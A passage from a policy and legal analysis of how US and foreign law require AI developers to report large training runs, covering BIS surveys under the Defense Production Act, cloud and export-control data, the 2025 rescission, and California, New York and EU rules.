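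A foreign cloud company with a data center in Texas probably counted as a US provider, because the 2021 order treated anyone located in the United States as a US person.

### What a developer's own report is worth

A developer knows far more than anyone else about its model, including its purpose, training data and test results. It also has reasons to report as little as possible. It may want to avoid follow-up questions, or to keep its plans from competitors in case the data leaks from the government.

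Lying in a report would have been risky. The section 705 penalty for refusing to answer is small, but deliberately giving the government false information is a separate federal crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. Many employees also know about a training run that occupies tens of thousands of chips. A company would more likely have read an unclear rule in its own favor, for example by treating pre-training and fine-tuning as separate runs that each stay below the threshold. BIS could hardly ask about a run it had never heard of, so a second source of information would have been most useful for finding omissions.

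A cloud company can provide one. It knows how many chips the customer rented and for how long, and has its own invoices. It is not entirely neutral, since it wants to keep the customer and may own part of it, as Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. But it would have little to gain from breaking the law to hide a customer's training run.

Such a third party usually exists because, according to Epoch AI, most leading developers don't own the chips they use. The cloud rule didn't require providers to report on American customers. BIS could have partly made up for this by surveying American cloud companies under section 705, but a foreign cloud company with no business in the United States could have ignored such a survey.

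### How much capacity US developers use abroad

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up there and about 10 percent in China, which leaves about 18 percent for all other countries.

These figures include chips for every kind of AI work, and Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading developers. Those developers likely have more than 72 percent of their computing power in the United States. The five largest AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks are all in the United States, and the companies behind them include SpaceX, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. The five sites have a combined capacity of about 4.4 gigawatts, or 28 percent of the total for the 99 sites tracked.

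The largest known project for a US developer abroad is in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* describes a data center that OpenAI will use, with chips that probably belong to G42, an Emirati technology company. No computing power was operating there in late November 2026, but Epoch AI expected the first 200 megawatts in December. That would equal about 253,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or a quarter of the computing power that OpenAI's largest site, in Abilene, Texas, has now. At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, the chips in Abu Dhabi could perform 10^26 operations in less than twelve days. Epoch AI projects eight times as much computing power there by early 2028, or twice Abilene's current level.

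War may change this schedule. In March 2026, Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and Iran's armed forces later named the OpenAI site as a target. The Emirates now plan to replace the single campus with smaller sites around the country, according to a Reuters report summarized in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan.

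OpenAI's plans in Europe have changed too. In April 2026 it paused a project in the United Kingdom, citing regulation and energy prices. Around the same time, Microsoft agreed to rent more than 30,000 chips in Narvik, Norway, from the cloud company Nscale, which had expected OpenAI to be its customer there (ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*). OpenAI said it would still use computing power in Norway, but through Microsoft. Under the 2024 proposal, OpenAI would have had to report any large training run there, whichever company it rented from. But with Microsoft involved, the US government could ask an American company about the rental.

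Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* projects 92 megawatts at the site by the end of 2026. A smaller site in southern Norway is already running, with 42 megawatts and the computing power of about 51,000 H100s. The American cloud company CoreWeave owns the chips, and Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* speculates that OpenAI may use them.

None of these figures separates training from serving users. Developers can use the same chips for both and switch between them as demand changes. Nscale originally advertised the Narvik site for "sovereign AI workloads across Europe", which suggests running AI services for European customers who want their data kept under local control. Known foreign sites also seem too small to be a leading developer's main training site. US developers therefore probably do most of their largest training runs in the United States for now, though a site like the one planned in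 Abu Dhabi could change this by 2028.

### What could replace a second source

#### Reports on clusters

The 2024 proposal would have required American cloud companies to report their large clusters, including those they rented to other American companies. BIS could have compared these reports with what developers told it about their training. Foreign cloud companies would not have had to report theirs, and American companies' foreign subsidiaries probably would not have had to either.

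Even with a complete list of clusters, BIS would not have known what companies did with them. It could have calculated the largest training run a cluster could perform in a given time if it knew the cluster's speed. That would have exposed a developer that claimed more training than its cluster could do, but one that claimed too little could have said it used the rest of the time to serve customers or run small experiments.

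The threshold for a reportable cluster was also ambiguous. In the Federal Register, BIS told companies how to count a multiplication and an addition, but didn't specify the precision of the numbers. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, and an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. CoreWeave's Norwegian site performs 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits, almost exactly the threshold, and about half that at 16 bits. Even at 40 percent of its 16-bit speed, the site could perform enough operations for a reportable training run in about eight weeks.

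Smaller sites make this problem worse. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly been looking for data centers of 20 to 30 megawatts while they wait for much larger ones (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*). A 30-megawatt data center with the same chips as CoreWeave's site would fall below the cluster threshold at either precision, but could perform 10^26 operations in less than three months. A developer would have to report a training run of that size, but the owner would not have to report the cluster.

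#### Chip exports

Exporting advanced chips to many countries requires a US license, so the government often knows who bought them. In Abu Dhabi, reported agreements would let G42, its American partner Oracle or both acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. BIS could use export license records to roughly estimate a foreign cloud company's capacity without asking the company.

The records show much less about what happens after delivery. A buyer can rent the chips to a US developer, use them itself or sell them on. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. It considers the difference consistent with large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. A US developer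 has little reason to rent smuggled chips, but smuggling makes it harder to estimate how much computing power remains in the countries where developers do rent.

In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, Chaudhry (2024) recommended a registry to track large collections of chips. The registry would be more useful than shipping records if owners had to update it whenever they moved or sold chips. But it would list only the owners, and the government would also need to know which developer was renting the chips.

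#### Satellite images and electricity

Large data centers are difficult to hide. Epoch AI estimates their computing power from satellite images, building permits, company statements and the amount of cooling equipment. In September 2026 its data covered an estimated 44 percent of global AI computing power (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). According to its methodology, Epoch AI usually learns of a site from an announcement, a news report or another database before it studies the images. It could therefore miss a project that nobody has announced. Governments have better satellites and intelligence, but they would also have to know where to look.

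Images also go out of date quickly. When Epoch AI updated its estimate in November 2026, its newest picture of the Abu Dhabi site was a year old. If the Emirates build some of the replacement sites underground, future pictures may show little more than entrances and power lines.

Electricity use can show whether a building is active. At full size, the Emirati campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). The grid operator would almost certainly notice that, but the United States would need the operator's cooperation to get precise data. Epoch AI puts a typical data center's average use at 60 to 80 percent of its capacity. A steady load could come from one huge training run or from millions of people asking questions.

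Neither images nor electricity data identify the customer. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, which uses Epoch AI's data, lists no owner or user for two sites in Malaysia with a combined power of almost 900 megawatts. Not knowing the customer is the most serious limit on checking a US developer's report, because BIS would need to connect the developer to a particular building.

#### Inspection and foreign law

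BIS could have used its inspection power under section 705 at a developer's offices in California to ask for training logs, rental contracts and invoices from a foreign cloud company. The invoices would probably have been the best substitute for a report from the cloud company, because that company would have written them and BIS could have compared them with the developer's payments. BIS would have needed some reason to suspect a problem, and staff who could tell whether the logs were complete.

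Inspecting a data center in Norway would have been harder, because officials generally can't exercise their powers in a foreign country without its consent. The 2024 proposal did not provide for inspections abroad. BIS would have had to ask the Norwegian government, or persuade the developer to arrange a visit with the cloud company. In Abu Dhabi, military secrecy could also be an obstacle, because the site is next to an air base that hosts American forces and the Emirates are considering moving sensitive military computing inside mountains.

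Foreign secrecy laws would also have made records harder to get, but would not have automatically excused an American developer. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987), the Supreme Court held that American courts could order French companies to produce documents even though a French law prohibited it. Judges should weigh the other country's interests before issuing such an order, and a company subject to conflicting laws may face a penalty in one country or the other. The case concerned a private lawsuit over a plane crash, so it supports a BIS demand only by analogy. It also would not help BIS get records from a foreign cloud company outside the jurisdiction of American courts.

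Data protection law is a smaller obstacle, because a count of operations or a bill for chip time contains almost no personal data. European courts can generally enforce a foreign agency's order for personal data only under an international agreement, and Norway applies the same rule. The law would matter more if BIS wanted to see a model's training data or how customers were using the machines.

#### Whistleblowers

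Employees may know things that a company leaves out of its reports. Chaudhry asked BIS to set up a confidential channel for workers at AI companies to share information vital to national defense. An engineer could have used it to report that a company was splitting one training run into several to stay below the threshold, which neither a satellite image nor an export record could show.

The proposal gave whistleblowers no reporting channel and no protection. Staff who came forward would have risked their jobs, and perhaps a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement. Workers at a foreign cloud company would have been less useful, since they may see only that a customer is using many chips, and their own country might punish them for telling the US government. BIS could not have relied on people coming forward every quarter, so whistleblowers would have helped mainly with serious violations.

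### The value of information without control

Neither reporting rule would have allowed the government to stop a training run. If a report described a dangerous model, BIS could have asked more questions, but it would have needed another legal power to delay the training or prevent the model's release.

Supporters could answer that the government has to know about a problem before it can decide what to do. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) agreed that the data would help officials understand American AI capabilities and vulnerabilities. The reports could also have been detailed, since the open-ended questions would have given BIS what LawAI called "extremely broad and flexible information-gathering capabilities".

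ITIF still objected to the proposal's computing thresholds, and thought the reports could particularly burden open-source projects because they often don't have a single conventional owner. The concern about open-source projects is weak at 10^26 operations, since anyone who can pay for that much training almost certainly has the backing of a company or institution that can file a report.

Opponents of the cloud rule questioned customer checks more broadly. In its comments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged the Commerce Department to consider findings that such checks were expensive, particularly for small businesses, and ineffective at reducing the abuse of cloud services at scale. Those findings were about cyberattacks and are less relevant to large training runs.

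CSET took a middle position on the cloud rule, recommending that BIS begin with customer identification alone and explain more clearly what it wanted to achieve by monitoring AI. This seems to me the better criticism, and it also applies to the developer reports. BIS explained at length why it wanted information about models, but was much less clear about what it would do if a report was alarming.

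If officials had learned from a report that a US developer was about to train a leading model in Abu Dhabi, for example, they could have warned it about threats to the site, helped it protect the weights from theft, or attached security conditions to the next export license for chips. These steps would have made theft or sabotage less likely, but would have done little about a model that was dangerous in its developer's own hands. Even if reporting had taken several times the 5,000 hours a year that BIS estimated for all companies together, it would have cost very little compared with the training itself.

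## What became of the duties after the order was rescinded in January 2025?

When President Trump rescinded the 2023 order, he ended the plan for regular reports on large AI models but left the legal authority for it in place. BIS's proposed rule for quarterly reports never took effect, but the agency can still send developers a mandatory questionnaire under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, as it did in January 2024. The Act has become less secure, because Congress let most of it lapse for six weeks in 2025 and has since renewed it only for months at a time.

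| Legal piece | After January 2025 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The 2023 order | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 | No effect |
| The survey of January 2024 | Companies had already answered | Complete, with the answers still confidential |
| The 2024 proposed rule | BIS issued no final version | Binds nobody |
| President Obama's 2012 order on industry studies | No change | In force |
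| The general BIS survey regulations | No change | In force |
| Section 705 | A lapse of most of the Act, then three extensions | In force until 11 December 2026, and arguably for two years after that |

### The revocation and the reasons for it

Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day in office through Executive Order 14148, which canceled dozens of President Biden's orders and memoranda. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which dealt only with AI and told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order and identify anything that might obstruct American dominance in AI. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind the actions identified, as far as the law allowed. It is unclear whether the reviewers ever considered the BIS proposal individually.

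The administration gave general reasons for rescinding the order. In January 2025 the White House said the 2023 order imposed unnecessarily burdensome requirements that would stifle private companies' innovation. Its AI Action Plan that July said the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform, which also accused Biden of imposing left-wing ideas on AI.

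The 2023 order mostly told federal agencies what to do. Its main binding duty on AI developers was to file the reports, so the complaint about burdens on companies was presumably aimed largely at that duty. That complaint is weak if BIS was even roughly right about how little work the reports would take. The concern about what the reports might lead to is more reasonable, because a government that collects test results every quarter will eventually want to act on a bad one. But that is an argument against later controls, which Trump could have refused while keeping the reports.

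Supporters of reporting mainly lost early notice, since the federal government again depended largely on what developers chose to tell it. The government stopped asking about models above 10^26 operations the month before the first publicly known one, Grok-3, came out in February 2025.

The answers to the 2024 survey did not replace the missing reports. Those answers describe companies' plans and tests from early 2024, and a developer's clusters and models change almost completely in two years. Companies have no duty to update their answers unless BIS asks again. Revoking the order did not require BIS to destroy the answers, and the confidentiality rules of section 705 still apply to them.

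### Why the power survived

Biden's executive order told the Commerce Department to collect reports, but the questionnaire's legal force came from section 705, which Congress enacted. Trump could rescind the order by himself, but only Congress can repeal section 705.

The chain of delegation from the President to BIS also survived. President Obama's 2012 order still directs the Secretary of Commerce to study the industrial base, and the general survey regulations still let BIS send mandatory questionnaires. BIS could therefore legally survey AI developers again without a new order from the President, though it is unlikely to do so under an administration that regards the earlier reports as a burden.

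If BIS had finalized its proposed rule before January 2025, revoking the 2023 order would not have repealed it, and BIS would normally have had to seek public comment before repealing the rule. BIS could still have stopped sending its follow-up questions, and the new Congress could have used the Congressional Review Act to overturn a rule issued so late in Biden's term, with simple majorities and the President's signature.

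### The unfinished proposal

It is unclear whether BIS has formally withdrawn the 2024 proposal (docket number BIS-2024-0047, regulation number 0694-AJ55), but this makes no difference to developers today.

The difference between abandoning a proposed rule and formally withdrawing it could matter to a later administration. A proposal has no fixed expiry date, so in principle BIS could still consider the comments on an abandoned one and issue a final rule. After a formal withdrawal, BIS would have to start again with a new proposal. Removing a proposal from the Unified Agenda, the government's twice-yearly list of planned regulations, does not by itself withdraw it.

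In practice, BIS would probably have to start the rulemaking again. It wrote the 2024 proposal to carry out an order that has since been rescinded, and its estimates of how many companies and models exceeded the thresholds are out of date. A court could also fairly object if BIS imposed a duty on today's developers after hearing comments only on the industry as it was in 2024.

### The Act's own expiry dates

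Congress has always made most of the Defense Production Act temporary. It has renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The renewals of 2014 and 2018 lasted for five and six years, but the recent ones have been much shorter:

- **30 September 2025:** The 2018 renewal runs out, and most of the Act lapses the next day.
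- **November 2025:** Congress revives the Act until 30 January 2026, in the law that ends a government shutdown. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) identifies it as Public Law 119-37.
- **December 2025:** Congress uses the annual defense policy act to extend the date to 30 September 2026.
- **2 September 2026:** Trump signs a stopgap spending law that extends the date to 11 December 2026.

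The last extension of the Defense Production Act moved its expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The change is in section 2004 of the stopgap funding law, as printed in the Congressional Record. Smith (2026), in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, lists several other authorities that the law extended but does not list the Act. The Senate passed the law by 90 votes to 6, and the House then cleared it by 370 to 48.

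#### Did section 705 lapse too?

During the 2025 lapse, agencies could not give new government contracts priority over a company's other work, though existing priority contracts continued (*Defense Production Act Lapse*, by the law firm Haynes Boone). The effect on section 705 is harder to determine because two parts of the Act support different conclusions.

BIS probably kept its power to demand information after 1 October 2025. Read alone, the expiry clause would have ended the power then, because section 705 isn't one of the four sections it exempts. But section 705 gives the President that power while the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards. The two-year extension would have no effect if the section expired with everything else, and courts try to avoid readings that leave part of a law without effect.

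A company could still have challenged a new survey, because the information was supposed to help administer the Act, most of which was no longer in force. Congress may have added the two years mainly to let officials investigate what companies had done while the Act was in force. A new study of AI developers would fit that purpose poorly, although the section also mentions industrial base studies.

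The 2025 lapse had little practical effect on AI reporting, because BIS was not collecting any reports and much of the government was closed. Had the proposed rule been in force, a developer planning a large training run that winter could have argued that it owed BIS nothing, since one of the rule's four notice dates, 15 October, fell in the middle of the lapse. The next notice date on that schedule is 15 January 2027, five weeks after the Act is now due to expire.

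Section 707, one of the exempt sections, stayed in force throughout the lapse. It protects a person from liability for anything that results from obeying an order or regulation under the Act. A developer that gave BIS information covered by a confidentiality agreement could have used this defense if its business partner sued.

#### Will Congress renew the Act again?

Renewal of the Defense Production Act is likely but not certain. On 3 December 2026 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step toward a package that would combine another stopgap funding bill with the annual defense policy bill (Rosenberg and Rainey 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Congress has used both kinds of law to extend the Act in the past year or so, and could use either again. Thune said negotiators might release the text within days. It is unclear whether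 the text will extend the Act, or for how long.

Any lapse in the Act would probably be short. It has lapsed twice in the past 40 years, in 1990–91 and in 2025, and Congress revived it both times. But the first lapse lasted about ten months, and many AI models remain their developer's best for less time than that.

### What the reform bill would change in section 705

The House bill mentioned earlier, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), would extend the Act until 30 September 2031 and leave the power to demand information largely as it is. The Congressional Research Service reports that the bill would raise the maximum fine for refusing to answer, and would raise the fine for officials who break the confidentiality rule by the same amount. The higher fine for officials would address the developers' fear of leaks a little.

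The bill would also prohibit the President from using information collected under the section to obtain sensitive personal information. This could restrict demands for training data containing private details and questions about the people who test a model, such as whether they have financial ties to the developer. It would hardly affect questions about computing power, clusters or the security of model weights.

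Some of the bill's changes outside section 705 would strengthen the case for AI reports. The bill would expand the Act's definition of national defense to include preparing for and responding to public health emergencies. That would give BIS a much more direct reason to ask whether a model could help someone obtain a biological weapon, a question that was the weakest part of its case in 2024. The bill would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology to study how technologies such as AI affect activities essential to national defense, which it would struggle to do well without information from developers.

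The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would add a requirement of an emergency or disaster, but only for the main Title I powers, so surveys would not be affected.

Members of both parties sponsored H.R. 7688, but as of mid-August 2026 nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. A June 2026 amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) appears designed to add similar text to the defense policy bill, but it is unclear whether the House adopted it. If Congress does not pass H.R. 7688 before its current term ends in early January 2027, the bill will expire and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

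### How the government has used the Act since

The Trump administration has objected to the AI reports but not to broad use of the Act. According to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), it has drawn on a $1 billion fund to support projects including coal plants, power lines and a natural gas pipeline. To justify some of this spending, Trump determined that natural gas capacity was critical to American defense operations. The administration would find it hard to argue that models used by the military fall outside national defense when it counts a pipeline between Pennsylvania and New York as part of it.

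These projects rely on Title III, which concerns funding, but BIS also still uses the survey power. In November 2026 it was surveying about 500 manufacturing entities. If each needs 11 hours, BIS's average for an industrial survey, the total is 5,500 hours, slightly more than BIS expected all AI developers together to spend on their reports in a year. The survey requires far less work per company, but the comparison makes it difficult to see the AI reports as an exceptional burden on industry.

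#### The threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The company did not want the military to use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Hegseth demanded that it accept all lawful uses. When Anthropic refused, he moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a measure that did not depend on the Act.

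The threat almost certainly concerned Title I rather than section 705, because Hegseth wanted a product on his own terms, not information. It is doubtful that even Title I would have let him change the terms on which Anthropic sold its models, as opposed to making the company fill military orders first.

The threat still affects the debate about reports, because a developer asked to describe its best models under the Defense Production Act would now have more reason to wonder what the government might demand next. The threat came two years after the first AI survey, but there is little sign that the survey led to it, since the administration that made the threat had abandoned the reports.

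### The AI Diffusion Rule

For a few months in 2025, it seemed that BIS would learn about American clusters abroad through an export control that did not depend on the 2023 order or the Defense Production Act. On 15 January, five days before Trump took office, the agency published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a license to send advanced AI chips to almost any country, with broad exceptions for companies that were headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries and used the chips in one of those countries.

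An American company that wanted large data centers elsewhere could apply for a special status that removed the need for individual licenses. In return, it had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and at least three quarters in the United States and the allied countries combined. It could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. For example, a company with computing power equal to one million Nvidia H100 chips could have put the equivalent of at most 70,000 in the United Arab Emirates.

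BIS could not have enforced those shares without knowing how much computing power a company had in total and where it was, so the AI Diffusion Rule would have filled the 2024 proposal's gap on the location of clusters. The rule also depended on where a company and its ultimate parent had their headquarters, so an American group could not have hidden behind a foreign subsidiary in the way it might have under the 2024 proposal.

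However, the information would have been incomplete for a US developer's training runs. Norway was one of the 18 allies, so an American company could have used an exception to build a cluster there without the special status. A developer that rented its machines would not have needed the status either, because the duty fell on whoever obtained the chips. A list of chips also would not have shown what anyone trained on them. The rule restricted exports of the weights of some unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but a developer would have had to describe a model to BIS only if it needed a license to export the weights.

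The rule could have revealed much more about the Gulf. It would have capped imports into a country such as the Emirates at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, unless the country had a special status or agreement. The first stage of the Abu Dhabi site that OpenAI plans to use is equivalent to about 253,000 H100s, five times the cap. The companies would therefore have had to negotiate with BIS and explain who would run the site and how they would protect it. They still need licenses for the chips, but under case-by-case arrangements.

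Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The diplomatic objection was strong, since the second tier included Poland, Switzerland and other friendly countries. But it applied to the ceilings, which BIS could have dropped while still asking American companies where they kept their chips.

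### Bringing the reports back

If the government wanted the information only once, it could get it fairly quickly through a new survey. Confirming that no federal agency already had adequate data would take more work than in 2024, because developers now disclose some information under later laws and agreements. BIS would have to ask for what those disclosures leave out.

The paperwork law would also require the White House budget office to approve the questions if they went to ten or more companies. Smaller surveys are generally exempt, but the government presumes that a survey of most of an industry reaches ten companies even when the industry has fewer. A company can't be punished for ignoring a survey that lacks a required approval. In 2023 and 2024, BIS took 88 days after the President's order to issue the questionnaire, and it could probably reuse much of that work.

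Regular reports would take longer. BIS could send a new survey every few months, but it would have to find each developer itself, and a company could complain that the agency was imposing a permanent duty without a regulation. To make companies report on their own, BIS would need a rule like the one it proposed in 2024. The Act requires at least 30 days for public comments on a regulation, except for temporary measures in urgent circumstances. BIS published the 2024 proposal more than ten months after Biden signed his order.

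Neither approach would strictly require a new executive order, but the President or a successor would want to replace the instructions in Executive Order 14179 so that BIS would not have to argue that the reports fit a policy of removing burdens on AI companies. Congress would also have to keep the Act in force, because during a lapse a company could refuse to file and leave the courts to decide whether the two extra years in section 705 covered its report.

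BIS would do better to write a new text than to revive the old one, because it could then close the gaps on cluster locations and foreign subsidiaries and reconsider the threshold of 10^26 operations.

How the government required the reports would affect how long they lasted. A later administration could end a series of surveys just by not sending the next one. It would normally have to ask for comments again to repeal a regulation, and only Congress could remove a duty written into permanent law.

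## Which reporting duties reach US developers that train abroad today?

As of early December 2026, no American law requires a developer to tell the federal government that it plans to train a large model, in the United States or abroad, and President Trump's main arrangements with AI companies are voluntary. California's law comes closest to the old federal duty. It can require a company to report on a model it never releases, but the company reports to a state emergency office and doesn't have to disclose where it trained the model. New York will apply similar rules from January 2027 to models with some link to the state. The European Union can require notice before training ends, but only from developers that bring their models to the European market.

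Suppose a Delaware company with headquarters in San Francisco and several billion dollars in annual revenue trains a general-purpose model on its own cluster in Norway, using 2 × 10^26 operations. Its staff use the model for research and programming, and the company never offers it to anyone else. Under the 2024 proposal, the company would have had to notify BIS before training began if it had planned the run early enough.

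### California's SB 53

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. The count includes later fine-tuning, whereas BIS left open in 2024 whether fine-tuning would count.

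Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The company in the example becomes a large frontier developer as soon as it starts training in Norway. It must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, including risks from its own use of its models, and how it protects unreleased weights. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

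The company also has to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. The company does not have to publish a transparency report on the model, because that duty begins only when a developer makes a model available to others.

California would therefore learn something about a model that the public never sees, but probably not until after training. The run takes about 58 days on a cluster at the BIS threshold, so the company could start and finish it between two summaries. "Internal use" also seems to cover what staff do with a model rather than its training. The company does not have to report how many operations it used for training or where its cluster is.

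Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. But the theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If hackers copied the weights from the Norwegian cluster and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report the theft to California. This omission is serious for training abroad, where theft is one of the main dangers.

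The statute doesn't specify what link to California a developer needs. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), addresses its advice to companies that do business in the state. A court would probably require some such link, because California courts presume that state laws do not govern conduct elsewhere unless the legislature clearly says so. The San Francisco company could hardly rely on this presumption, since its managers assess the risks and write the reports in California. A developer based in Texas that trained in Norway and gave no one else access to the model would have a much better case.

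SB 53 is not limited to US companies, so if a Norwegian subsidiary trained the model, the subsidiary would be the frontier developer. Its parent's revenue would count toward the $500 million threshold. But California would need jurisdiction over the subsidiary, and the law does not expressly require the parent to report for it.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, a hundred times the maximum fine under section 705. Officials may forward incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the federal government, but the forwarding provision doesn't mention the quarterly summaries. The federal government might therefore never see these summaries, which are the only documents the company in the example has to file regularly.

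California was still working out how to implement the law in November 2026, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). The state's Department of Technology has to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify that a developer is covered, which is especially difficult when the computers are abroad.

### New York's RAISE Act

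New York's governor signed an amended version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's computing and revenue thresholds and also requires quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and the penalty rises to up to $3 million for repeated violations.

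Unlike the California law, the RAISE Act states its geographic scope. It applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". If everyone who works on the Norwegian model is in San Francisco or Norway, the Act does not apply. If a team in the company's Manhattan office writes some of the training code, the company is arguably developing the model partly in New York. If staff there use the finished model, it is probably operating there too. The Act doesn't define "developed" or "operating", so it is unclear how small a contribution would bring a model within its scope.

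The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), describes the Act as applying to developers who make their models available in New York. That reading would exclude any model used only in-house, which seems too narrow because the legislature listed development and operation separately from deployment.

A large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement must give the company's names, its main address and New York offices, its major owners and three contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. The statement doesn't have to list each training run, so a registered company could begin a new one without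 telling the state.

The New York office can require more information in the statement, presumably including where a developer's clusters are. It may also pass the quarterly summaries to other government bodies. New York could therefore become a better source of information for federal officials than California, but only for models with a link to New York.

Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). That law, SB 315, also uses the threshold of 10^26 operations.

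### The European Union's notification duty

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, as Latham & Watkins explain in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that the model will meet it.

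This duty is the closest current equivalent to the BIS notice, because the size of a training run triggers it and it can apply before release. In the example, the model would pass 10^25 operations in just under three days. The company would know before training began that the model would pass that threshold, since it planned a run 20 times that size.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are established. A US company that trains in Texas and sells its model in Germany therefore has to notify the Commission. A company that trains in Europe but keeps the model to itself generally does not, whether its cluster is in Sweden, which is in the EU, or in Norway, which is outside the EU but adopts many of its market rules. The Act also excludes research and development on a model before it reaches the market.

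These provisions fit together awkwardly because the notice can be due during training, before the model is on the market. The duty therefore seems to depend on the developer's plans. A company that intends to sell the model in Europe should notify the Commission early. One that hasn't decided could argue that it isn't yet a provider, and the Commission would find that hard to disprove.

A model that its developer uses internally can still fall under the Act. According to the preamble, a developer that builds its own model into a product it sells has placed the model on the market. It exempts purely internal processes only if they are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. If the San Francisco company used its Norwegian model to run a service for European customers, it would probably have to notify the Commission. Using the model only to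 help staff write code is more likely to fall under the exemption.

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires developers to submit information showing that a model meets the threshold for systemic risk, but it doesn't mention the cluster's location. Developers send this notice to the European Commission, so US officials would have to learn of it from the Commission or the developer. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk. Since most leading US developers want European customers, the EU should hear about most of their commercial models. It is much less likely to hear about a model that a company keeps for its own use.

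### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which told agencies to design a voluntary framework for the government to learn about advanced models. The framework covers models based on their ability in cyber operations rather than the amount of computing used to train them. The government measures this ability with classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models".

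A developer may ask whether a model it is still developing qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Latham & Watkins point out that the government's review would come earlier than one tied to public release. The review still depends on a planned release to someone, and the company in the example plans none, so the 30-day period would never begin.

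The order doesn't distinguish between models trained in the United States and abroad. A US company could offer the government access to a model trained in Norway, but doesn't have to. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or the criteria for covered models are too narrow. A model that is excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking might not qualify, even if its developer wanted to take part.

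Three days after the order, Trump signed a national security memorandum that directs agencies to work with industry on protecting data centers and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, this work could include sharing information and testing security together. Officials might learn about a foreign cluster this way if its owner wanted help protecting it.

#### The unpublished terms

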